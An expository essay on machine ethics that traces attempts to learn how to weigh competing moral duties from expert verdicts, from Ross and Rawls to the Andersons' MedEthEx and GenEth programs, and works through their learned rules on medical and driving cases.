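# Learning how to weigh competing duties from expert verdicts on hard cases

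## Why conflicting duties need a way of being weighed

A doctor whose patient refuses a life-saving treatment faces a conflict between moral duties. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a man with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses to take it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. The duties to protect the patient from harm and to improve his life both favour trying again, while the duty to respect his control over his own body favours accepting. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own.

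An answer of this kind is a *verdict*, an expert's judgment of which available action is right in a particular case. A *hard case* is one in which at least two duties favour different actions, even if experts agree on the answer. The antibiotic case is hard in this sense, although Anderson and colleagues regard its answer as settled.

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tried to use experts' verdicts on hard cases to build programs that can decide new ones. They fit a logical rule, a set of numbers or a trained model to the cases and verdicts. The attempt is worth making because the best-known moral theory with several independent duties deliberately gives no procedure for settling conflicts between them, although some other theories do have one.

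### Ross's list of duties

That theory comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued against two simpler views in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Immanuel Kant had held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, admit no exception. G. E. Moore had held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross tested both views on promises. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and on the way could help the victims of an accident. Almost everyone would break the promise, so Kant's view is too strict. Now suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Moore's view requires breaking it. Ross thought most people would disagree, and he wrote in the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that only a much greater disparity would justify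 breaking the promise.

Ross's alternative was the *prima facie duty*, a duty that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation. He meant a real feature of the situation, and he apologised for the Latin because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight. The promise to the friend still counts after the accident, but for less than the victims' need.

Ross named seven such duties and did not claim that the list was complete. Fidelity is the duty to keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie in conversation. People owe reparation for their own past wrongs and gratitude for services they have received. Justice is the duty to prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve. Beneficence is the duty to make others better off, self-improvement is the duty to improve one's own character and understanding, and non-maleficence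 is the duty not to injure anyone. Later in the book Ross folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties.

Ross did not rank these duties. He defined the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he thought that "no general rules" could be laid down for estimating how stringent one duty is compared with another. He did offer some rough comparisons. He held that the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are highly stringent, and that not injuring people is more binding than helping them, so in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive. For the rest he quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." He compared judging a particular act to judging a poem, which can be beautiful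 in some respects and not in others, and whose overall beauty nobody deduces by tallying them. He considered the general duties self-evident but verdicts on particular acts only probable opinion. He admitted that such judgment is highly fallible, but he saw no other guide.

Ross's two examples show why a simple ranking of duties would not work. If fidelity always came before beneficence, the accident victims would have to wait, and if beneficence always came first, a single extra unit of good would justify breaking a promise. Handling both cases requires something like an exchange rate between the duties, specifying how much good it takes to justify breaking a promise of a given seriousness. Ross said only, in effect, that it takes much more than one extra unit in a thousand.

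Many readers have found this unsatisfying. The American philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory with no account of how to weigh its principles is only "half a conception". Anderson and colleagues object that people could rationalise whatever they felt like doing by calling the duty that supports it the most important. They also say that the theory can be inconsistent, since one duty may make an act right while another makes the same act wrong. This last objection seems mistaken, because an act can be prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another without contradiction. Ross introduced the term partly to make this point. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer. Ross replied that his opponents were no better off, because a follower of Moore who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has only an opinion to go on. That is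 a fair point against Moore, but it still gives the doctor no way to weigh the conflicting duties.

### The four principles of medical ethics

Medical ethics has the same gap. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) sets out a framework that Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, calls probably the most popular in the field. Its four principles are respect for autonomy (a person's capacity to make their own decisions), nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. The last three resemble duties on Ross's list, which has no counterpart to respect for autonomy.

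Beauchamp explains in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994) that doctors traditionally put the patient's medical interest first. In 1803 the British physician Thomas Percival held that a patient loses the right to a truthful answer when the truth might kill him. Patients' rights to decide for themselves have gained ground against this tradition only recently. The balance between a patient's good and a patient's choice has therefore shifted within medicine, so verdicts collected from Percival's colleagues would probably have taught a different lesson from verdicts collected today.

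In Beauchamp's account, the four principles are firm obligations, but any of them can give way when it conflicts with another. He rejects a system "layered by priorities" and says that judgment is unavoidable. In his view, this does not make decisions arbitrary as long as the person deciding stays within what the principles demand. *Compassionate Principlism* reports an objection from K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert that, without a moral theory to tie them together, the principles yield no clear and specific rules for action.

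Beauchamp's main remedy is *specification*, which means filling in a principle's details until the conflict disappears. A doctor who also runs a clinical trial owes care to present patients and knowledge to future ones. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects, and another allows it if they disclose the double role. In the antibiotic case, a hospital might adopt the rule that doctors accept every fully autonomous refusal by a competent adult. But whoever sets this rule must weigh the patient's life against his choice to decide that it is right, so specification moves the weighing from the doctor treating the patient to the people who set the rules.

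Shea argues that weighing duties well requires a theory of what is good and bad for people, because the stringency of a principle depends on the importance of the goods and evils at stake. Beauchamp and Childress do make one general comparison, which matches one of Ross's. In a passage from their book quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, they describe duties not to injure others as more stringent than duties to benefit them. This comparison doesn't help in the antibiotic case, because both duties favour trying again.

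### Rawls's competent judges

If the theories do not supply the weights, people who already weigh duties well might. Ross hinted at this when he wrote that a theorist must build on the verdicts of "the best people", after comparing those verdicts and removing contradictions. Two decades later, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) turned this idea into a procedure. He asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which of several conflicting interests should come first, and he began with the people who judge such conflicts.

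For Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case. The judge looks for reasons on each side, reconsiders when new evidence appears, and tries to allow for personal bias. The judge must also be able to imagine every interest in the conflict as if it were their own. Rawls does not require training in ethics. He also refuses to define competence by the principles a judge holds, because then the judges' agreement with a principle would not be evidence for it.

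Only some of these people's judgments qualify as *considered judgments*. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, have looked carefully into the facts, have given everyone concerned a hearing and feel sure of the answer. Competent judges at other times and places must decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and a third do not know, Rawls discards all their judgments on that type of case.

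He then looks for principles that would give the same answers. A set of principles is an *explication* of the judgments if any competent person who applied it consistently to the same cases would reach the same result in every one. A considered judgment consists only of the facts, the conflicting interests and the interest the judge prefers, without the judge's reasons. The procedure therefore goes from cases with answers to general principles that reproduce those answers, which is close to what computer scientists now call supervised learning.

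Rawls wanted principles to do more than reproduce the judges' answers. Competent judges should also accept them after open discussion, and they should settle new and troublesome cases to the satisfaction of nearly everyone. Finally, a good principle should sometimes lead people to give up a judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have chosen to change. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the judgment.

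This two-way correction, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, later became known as *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow version matches principles to a person's initial judgments with only minor changes. The wide version also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories, and allows any judgment to be revised. Beauchamp and Childress use the method to specify their principles.

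Anderson and colleagues say that their approach, the first attempt to learn a rule for medical dilemmas from ethicists' verdicts, essentially adopts it too. The resemblance is partial, because their procedure can revise the learned principle to fit a new verdict but has no step where experts reconsider their verdicts in light of the principle.

Anderson and colleagues also depart from Rawls in their choice of cases and judges. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases and preferred conflicts that are "not especially difficult" and likely to arise in ordinary life. Anderson and colleagues find or create dilemmas, though they share his insistence on agreement. Rawls also required that judgments not be made by consciously applying an ethical principle, since a principle cannot be tested on answers it produced. The reason Anderson and colleagues give for the antibiotic verdict is a principle, that a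 health worker must respect the fully autonomous decision of a competent adult. An ethicist who reached the verdict by applying that principle has not given independent evidence for the principle. Professional ethicists seem more likely than other people to judge this way, so their expertise is a disadvantage here as well as an advantage.

### The opening case in numbers

A program can learn from a verdict only if the case is in a form it can process. Anderson and colleagues score each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The *duty difference* is one action's score on a duty minus the alternative's, and it measures how much better the first action satisfies that duty. The last column below shows the duty differences for the antibiotic case, with the score for trying again subtracted from the score for accepting.

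| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Duty difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

A *weight* is a number saying how much a duty counts against the others when they are added up. Multiply each duty difference by its weight, add the results, and a positive total favours accepting. If every weight is 1, the total is −4 − 4 + 3 = −5, and the sum favours trying again, contrary to the verdict. If nonmaleficence and beneficence keep a weight of 1, the total becomes positive only when autonomy has a weight above 8/3, or about 2.7. The single verdict does not fix the weight of autonomy, but it rules out every value below that threshold. (The weights are for illustration; Anderson and colleagues learned a logical rule instead.)

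Someone might try to learn three things from the example. One is which duties matter. If the only duties were Ross's non-maleficence and beneficence, the table would not have its bottom row, and no positive weights could produce the verdict.

The right choice also depends on how strongly the case engages each duty. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy only because the doctor believes it is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands his situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. If he had refused because of a false rumour about the drug, accepting would score +1 and the duty difference would fall to +2. With the same weights as before, 3 on autonomy and 1 on each of the other duties, the total would drop from +1 to −2, and the doctor should try again.

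Ross left the trade-off between duties to perception, and it is hard to separate from how the duties are scored. Beauchamp describes nonmaleficence as avoiding causing harm, whereas Anderson and colleagues also count harm that an action fails to prevent. On the narrower reading, a doctor who accepts the refusal does not cause the death, so both actions could score 0 on that duty. Autonomy would then need a weight of only 4/3 to produce the same verdict, half of what it needed before. A learned weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the duties were scored.

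Attempts to learn how to weigh competing duties from people's judgments fall roughly into three periods. In the 2000s, researchers used rule induction, in which a program searches for a logical rule that fits a small number of cases decided by ethicists. From the late 2010s, others gathered judgments from many ordinary people, mostly online. In the 2020s, developers of language models turned to professional annotators, including doctors and lawyers, to compare the models' answers or write the criteria for grading them.

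## Inducing a rule from four medical cases

The antibiotic case was one of four on which Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. From the four verdicts, the program learned a *decision principle*, an explicit rule that picks the preferable of two actions from their duty differences. MedEthEx was the group's third program, and their dissatisfaction with the first two shaped its design.

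### From sums of pleasure to several duties

The group's first program was JEREMY, which Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson date to 2004 on their project website, Machine Ethics. It is named after Jeremy Bentham, a founder of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Bentham called this method "moral arithmetic". In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) describe the theory as ideally suited to a first program.

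The user of JEREMY names the people each action would affect, and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely it is. The program converts the five possible answers about pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three about likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total.

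Suppose a doctor used JEREMY on the antibiotic case and considered only the patient. Trying again might have a moderate chance of making him very happy, because he would live, so it would score 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Accepting the refusal might be very likely to leave him somewhat content, so it would score 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. JEREMY would then recommend trying again, without taking into account that the decision concerns the patient's own body.

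Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow the theory better than a person could, since a machine can do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every available action. They objected to the theory itself because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists reject. They kept one element of it, scoring an action on a duty by combining how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects.

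Their next program, W.D., was named after Ross's initials and replaced the single sum with several of his duties. The group described its early work in *Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*, published in the 2005 machine ethics symposium papers of AAAI, the American association for AI research. How W.D. weighed the duties is less clear. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, report that it used *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all positive examples and no negative ones. They also write that MedEthEx gave each duty a weight and chose the action with the largest weighted sum, but the rule Anderson and colleagues published for MedEthEx has no weights or sums. The weighted sum may belong to an earlier design. By 2006 the group had rejected linear weights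 as not expressive enough, citing the symposium paper.

### One dilemma, 18 cases

MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has rejected the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

Anderson and colleagues had practical reasons for starting here. Beauchamp and Childress's framework has four principles, compared with Ross's seven duties, and this dilemma involves all but justice. One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health workers usually know enough about a patient to judge how strongly each duty applies. Anderson and colleagues also believed that ethicists agree more about medicine than about other applied fields, which matters because the program can learn only where experts agree.

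They gave each score a fixed meaning:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will likely prevent severe harm | The action will likely improve quality of life significantly | The worker accepts a refusal that seems fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will likely prevent some harm | It will likely improve quality of life somewhat | The worker accepts a refusal that does not seem fully autonomous |
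| 0 | It will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will likely improve quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | It will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved quality of life somewhat | The worker tries again |
| −2 | It will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved quality of life significantly | Not used |

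Each duty difference can run from −4 to +4, so three duties allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. Very few of these can arise in the dilemma, because the scores of the two actions mirror each other. If trying again to persuade the patient would prevent severe harm, accepting the refusal would allow it, and the scores are +2 and −2. If some harm is at stake, they are +1 and −1, and if none is at stake, both are 0. Nonmaleficence therefore has three possibilities, and so does beneficence, by the same reasoning. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 or +1 depending on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

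The mirroring makes the problem small, but it also builds in assumptions about medicine. In all 18 cases the treatment either helps or makes no difference, so a drug that might save the patient but could also cause serious injury doesn't fit naturally among them. Trying again also gets credit for everything the treatment would achieve, as though a second conversation were likely to work. The man who refuses the antibiotic has long-standing religious beliefs, so another attempt would probably fail, yet it scores +2 for preventing his death.

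### The four verdicts

The antibiotic case is training case 1, and its verdict is to accept the patient's decision. In training case 2, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of the symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. This bad information means his decision is not fully autonomous, but Anderson and colleagues judge that the doctor should accept it, since the benefit is too small to justify trying to change his mind.

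In training case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses further chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, despite clear evidence to the contrary, that he no longer has cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him, since the patient will otherwise die sooner and might later regret losing the time.

In training case 4, a man has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove the growth, but he refuses it because he is resigned to being an outcast. His doctor believes the refusal comes from depression and that the surgery could transform his life. The doctor should try again to persuade him.

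The table below gives the duty differences, with the score of the alternative subtracted from the score of the right action.

| Training case | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious refusal | Accept | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| 2. Symptom relief, false rumour | Accept | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − (−1) = +2 |
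| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | Try again | 1 − (−1) = +2 | 1 − (−1) = +2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, depression | Try again | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − (−2) = +4 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The program receives only the three numbers for each case, so its result depends heavily on how someone chose them. In the chemotherapy case, dying sooner counts as a harm and missing a somewhat longer life counts as a lost benefit, although both seem to describe the same few months. In the virus case, the untreated symptoms count as a lost benefit but not as a harm.

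An ethicist could reasonably have scored those symptoms as a mild preventable harm too. Accepting would then have duty differences of −2, −2 and +2 in the virus case, the same as in the chemotherapy case. The two cases would be identical to the program but have opposite verdicts, and no rule over these three duties could fit both. The four verdicts are consistent only because the ethicist drew a fine distinction between harming someone and failing to benefit them before any learning began.

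### How the search works

The program has to learn a relation that Anderson and colleagues call *supersedes*, which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable. It expresses the relation as a set of *clauses*, each of which is a list of conditions. One action supersedes another if it meets every condition in at least one clause. In MedEthEx, a clause sets a lower bound on each duty difference. For instance, it might require the action to be at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.

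Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because they did not know what form the relation between duties takes. It might rank some duties and leave others unranked. It might not be transitive, so action A could beat B and B could beat C without A beating C. ILP does not require these questions to be settled in advance. It also allows an automatic check that the rule never contradicts itself on the cases. Dyoub and colleagues add that ILP can learn from few examples, which suits a field with few decided cases, and that it produces rules people can read and correct.

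Learning also requires negative examples, in which the relation does not hold, and the program derives these from the same verdicts. If accepting supersedes trying again in the antibiotic case, then trying again does not supersede accepting. Swapping the actions reverses every sign, so the positive example (−4, −4, +3) yields the negative example (+4, +4, −3). Four verdicts therefore give eight training examples.

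The search starts from a clause that covers everything and raises its bounds only enough to exclude the negative examples. When no single clause can keep all the positive examples and exclude all the negative ones, the program adds another. Anderson and colleagues print the final clauses without the intermediate steps, but applying this procedure by hand to the four cases in order reproduces the clauses exactly.

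1. All three bounds start at −4, the lowest possible difference, so any action supersedes any other. The antibiotic case supplies the negative example (+4, +4, −3), which this clause wrongly covers. Its first two numbers are already the highest possible, so only the autonomy bound can exclude it. That bound rises to −2.
2. The virus case supplies the negative example (0, +2, −2), which still meets the bounds. The autonomy bound rises to −1. One clause now fits both verdicts, and in this dilemma it amounts to "always accept", because trying again is always at least 2 points worse on autonomy. Two verdicts in favour of accepting have taught the program nothing else.
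3. The chemotherapy case breaks this clause in both directions. Its positive example (+2, +2, −2) falls outside, and its negative example (−2, −2, +2) falls inside. To exclude the negative example and keep the antibiotic case, the autonomy bound must rise to +3, which loses the virus case. The virus case therefore gets its own clause, with a nonmaleficence bound of −1 and an autonomy bound of −1. The chemotherapy case gets another, with a nonmaleficence bound of +1 and an autonomy bound of −2.
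4. The surgery case, (0, +4, −2), satisfies none of the three clauses, so it gets a fourth, with a beneficence bound of +3 and an autonomy bound of −2. Its negative example (0, −4, +2) still falls inside the clause for the virus case, and raising the beneficence bound there to −3 excludes it.

Differences in nonmaleficence and beneficence are always even in this dilemma, but many of the final bounds are odd because the search stops one point above the nearest negative example. In practice, a bound of +1 on nonmaleficence therefore means a difference of +2 or +4.

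### The learned rule and the other 14 cases

The names in the table below only distinguish the clauses. The last column shows how many of the 18 cases each clause settles that no clause above it settles.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Learned from | Cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | −4 | −4 | +3 | Antibiotic | 9 |
| Low stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 | Virus | 2 |
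| Harm | +1 | −4 | −2 | Chemotherapy | 6 |
| Large benefit | −4 | +3 | −2 | Surgery | 1 |

A bound of −4 excludes nothing, so the full-autonomy clause has only one real condition. An autonomy difference of +3 arises only when a worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal. Under this clause, the worker should therefore accept every such refusal, whatever the consequences for the patient, which settles half the cases. The other three clauses cover refusals that are not fully autonomous. The worker should try again if any harm or a large improvement in quality of life is at stake, and otherwise accept. Anderson and colleagues summarize the rule by saying that a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous when accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

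The counts add up to 18, and the rule never favours both actions in the same case. Four verdicts can settle many cases because each one also applies to similar cases. In the antibiotic case, nonmaleficence and beneficence weigh against accepting as heavily as possible, and accepting is still right. It must then also be right for a fully autonomous patient with less to lose. This step needs no further verdict, only the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. Anderson and colleagues call this step a commonsense inference, and it settles the other eight cases of full autonomy.

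The nine cases in which the refusal is not fully autonomous are more revealing. This is the rule's advice on them:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (surgery) |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Commonsense inference from the four verdicts also fills most of this table, settling 12 of the other 14 cases. If the doctor should accept when some benefit is at stake, the doctor should also accept when there is none. If some harm and some benefit together justify trying again, so do larger amounts of either. The verdicts don't settle the remaining two cases, in which some or severe harm is at stake but no benefit. The rule recommends trying again in both because the search favors broad clauses, and no negative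 example required a limit on beneficence in the harm clause.

Anderson and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy, since it covers the space around a positive example until it reaches a negative one, and they call some of that space "somewhat speculative". They also acknowledge that this implementation is biased towards limiting as few duties as possible, and that other sets of clauses could cover the same positive cases. But the speculation affects one of their conclusions. They write that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence.

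In the table, that priority rests on a single comparison between some harm alone, which justifies trying again, and some benefit alone, which does not. The virus case supports the claim about benefit, but none of the four verdicts supports the claim about harm, because the chemotherapy case involves both duties.

A different rule fits the four verdicts equally well but gives harm no priority over benefit. Under this rule, the doctor accepts every fully autonomous refusal. For other refusals, the doctor adds the differences on nonmaleficence and beneficence in favour of trying again, and tries again if the total is at least 4. The virus case has a total of 2, so the doctor accepts. The chemotherapy case (2 + 2) and the surgery case (0 + 4) both reach 4, so the doctor tries again. The rule differs from the MedEthEx rule only where some harm and no benefit are at stake. The four cases are therefore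 not evidence for Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help, though he may well be right.

An expert verdict on that cell would help decide between the two rules. To add one, the ethicist enters the new case into the program's training module, estimates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and says which action is right. The module stores the example and revises any clause that conflicts with it.

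The revision can have side effects. Suppose an ethicist decided that the doctor should accept when a refusal is not fully autonomous and only some harm is at stake. The harm clause would have to shrink, with a beneficence bound of +1. The new verdict would also need its own clause, and the widest one available has bounds of −4 on nonmaleficence, −1 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. That clause would also cover the neighbouring cell, so a verdict about a minor harm would make the program advise accepting a poorly informed refusal that leads to *severe* harm, until another verdict corrected it. Someone who reads the clauses could spot the problem at once, which is an advantage of having a rule in this form.

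### Using the program, and the source of its verdicts

A nurse who consulted MedEthEx would not need to know the scoring scales. The interface asks questions about the case, and each answer leads either to another question or to a score for one of the duties. The program then uses automated theorem proving to test whether either action supersedes the other under the learned rule. If one does, the program presents it as the right action.

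The quality of the advice depends heavily on those answers. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an antibiotic case in which the program advises the nurse to try again, the opposite of the verdict in training case 1. In this version the patient might not foresee the consequences of refusing, so his decision is less than fully autonomous. The duty differences for trying again become +4, +4 and −2, which satisfy the harm clause, so a single point on autonomy reverses the advice. The rule cannot help determine whether the patient's decision is really his own, which is the hardest question in such a case.

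Anderson and colleagues built a program that gives advice rather than one that acts on its own. They expected the public to accept it more easily because people would still make the decisions. Such a program can also prompt its user for missing facts and leave a decision to the user when ethicists disagree. Nallur notes that the nurse was free to ignore the advice, and that the group designed the system as a proof of concept and never tested it in practice with human users. There is therefore no evidence about whether nurses would score cases consistently or whether the program would improve their decisions.

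The verdicts came from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for patients who cannot make their own, and from the project's own ethicist. According to Anderson and colleagues, the ethicist's views reflect a general consensus. The ethicist appears to be Susan Leigh Anderson, the only philosopher among the article's three authors. The Andersons later wrote in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that experts in ethics have clear intuitions about this type of dilemma.

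That may be true of the four training cases, none of which has a surprising answer. But Anderson and colleagues do not report asking a panel of ethicists, measuring how often its members agreed, or collecting separate verdicts on the other 14 cases, though they plot those cases as having a right answer. The group that chose the duties and set the scales also supplied some of the verdicts, and then judged the resulting principle plausible. Having an outside ethicist score the same patients without seeing the published numbers would have been a more demanding test, especially of the distinction between the virus patient's symptoms and the cancer patient's lost months.

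## Discovering the duties themselves by questioning an ethicist

MedEthEx could learn only after someone had chosen its three duties and defined what each score meant. A slightly different score for the virus patient would have given it two contradictory cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later program, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", that uses such contradictions as clues. It starts with no duties and builds a list in dialogue with an ethicist.

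GenEth starts from *features*, which are morally relevant properties of an action, such as the harm it does or the respect it shows for someone's autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which a feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature has a duty to maximize or minimize it, so an action that does harm to degree 2 scores −2 on the duty to minimize harm. The program represents an action only by its list of duty scores. A case is the list of differences between the right action's duty scores and the alternative's, and a principle is a set of clauses with lower bounds on those differences, as in MedEthEx.

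The ethicist first describes a type of dilemma and its two possible actions. For each example, the ethicist then names the features, gives their degrees and says which action is right. GenEth adds new features to its list, widens its scales when a degree falls outside them, and relearns the principle.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take over or leave the driver in control. These are the six cases and their duty differences, where every duty is a duty to maximize the feature named:

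| Case | Right action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Keeping to speed limit | Preventing imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane on a clear road | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
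| 4. Lone driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

### How a contradiction exposes a missing duty

If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. GenEth reports a contradiction when an ethicist's verdicts break this rule. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the recorded features and degrees don't capture. The ethicist then has to name a feature that only one case has, or use a wider scale on which the cases get different degrees.

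The driving cases show how this would work. Suppose GenEth knew only the duties about collisions, lanes and autonomy, which are enough for cases 1 and 2. Case 6 would then be (0, 0, −2): taking over is right although it is 2 points worse on autonomy and no better on anything else. In case 1 taking over has exactly the same numbers, and it is wrong. To remove the contradiction, the ethicist must say what makes the cases different, which is the danger to a person. (In the article, the feature of imminent harm had already come in with case 3, so this clash never occurred.)

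A scale can also be too coarse. Suppose the ethicist thinks the car should stop a driver who greatly exceeds the speed limit but tolerate one who is slightly over it. If the scores for keeping to the limit run only from −1 to +1, taking over has a difference of +2 on that duty in both cases, and the verdicts contradict each other. On a scale from −2 to +2, serious speeding can have a difference of +4, as it does in case 5.

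A third way to resolve the contradiction is to give up one of the verdicts. Anderson and Anderson allow for this when they say that the cases must differ "if the original determinations are correct". GenEth is closer to reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx, because a contradiction gives the ethicist a reason to reconsider a verdict as well as the duties.

But when the program finds a contradiction, it shows only that something is missing, and the ethicist has to work out what. Any two real situations differ in countless ways, and naming the colour of the car would remove the contradiction just as effectively as naming the danger to a pedestrian. A missing duty also goes unnoticed until two cases happen to contradict each other.

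The program also depends on the ethicist for the direction of each duty. Anderson and Anderson write that GenEth infers the direction from the verdict. A feature that is present in the better action, or absent from the worse one, gives a duty to maximize that feature, and the reverse gives a duty to minimize it. This cannot be the whole procedure, because in a hard case some feature favours the losing action. In the hospital case, the better action is to let the driver go on speeding. Applied literally, this rule would produce a duty to *minimize* keeping to the speed limit. The article lists a duty to maximize it, so the ethicist presumably corrected the direction, perhaps in the dialog window for confirming each case.

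### Learning the driving principle

GenEth uses the same search as MedEthEx and repeats it after each new case. Anderson and Anderson print the result after each of the first four cases:

| After case | An action is preferable if | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy ≥ −1 | Never take over |
| 2 | Lane ≥ +1, *or* lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Take over only to keep the car in its lane |
| 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
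| 4 | Lane ≥ +1, *or* collision ≥ +1, *or* lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | Take over to keep the car in its lane or to prevent a collision |

The hospital case adds two duties to the list but doesn't change the principle. The existing rule already favors leaving a speeding driver alone, out of respect for autonomy, whether or not anyone in the car needs a doctor. The principle can therefore lead to the same verdict as the ethicist's for a reason that has little to do with the ethicist's reason.

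With the hay bale, taking over is better by 4 points on imminent harm, the largest difference the scale allows, and by only 1 point on collision. The search still picks collision, because a bound on collision is enough to separate the right action from the wrong one. The four-case principle would leave the driver in control in case 6, where the car is heading for a person, because nobody had yet told the program that a threat to someone's life is enough reason to act.

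Cases 5 and 6 correct this, and the final principle has five clauses. The names are only labels.

| Clause | Conditions | Cases that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Lane ≥ +1 | 2 |
| Collision | Collision ≥ +1 | 4 |
| Harm | Harm ≥ +1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speeding | Speed limit ≥ +1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Driver's choice | Lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all ≥ −1 | 1 |

The article's text swaps two cases, assigning case 1 to the speeding clause and case 5 to the driver's-choice clause, though this error does not affect the principle. Case 1 has a difference of 0 on the speed limit, but the speeding clause requires +1. Case 5 has a difference of −2 on autonomy, while the driver's-choice clause requires at least −1.

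Anderson and Anderson summarise the principle as requiring the car to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and some pairs of clauses can favour opposite actions in the same situation. The speeding clause is also very strict. If slight speeding scores −1 and stopping it scores +1, taking over satisfies the clause, so the car would take control from a driver just over the limit. The clause's bound is +1 because no training case required a higher one.

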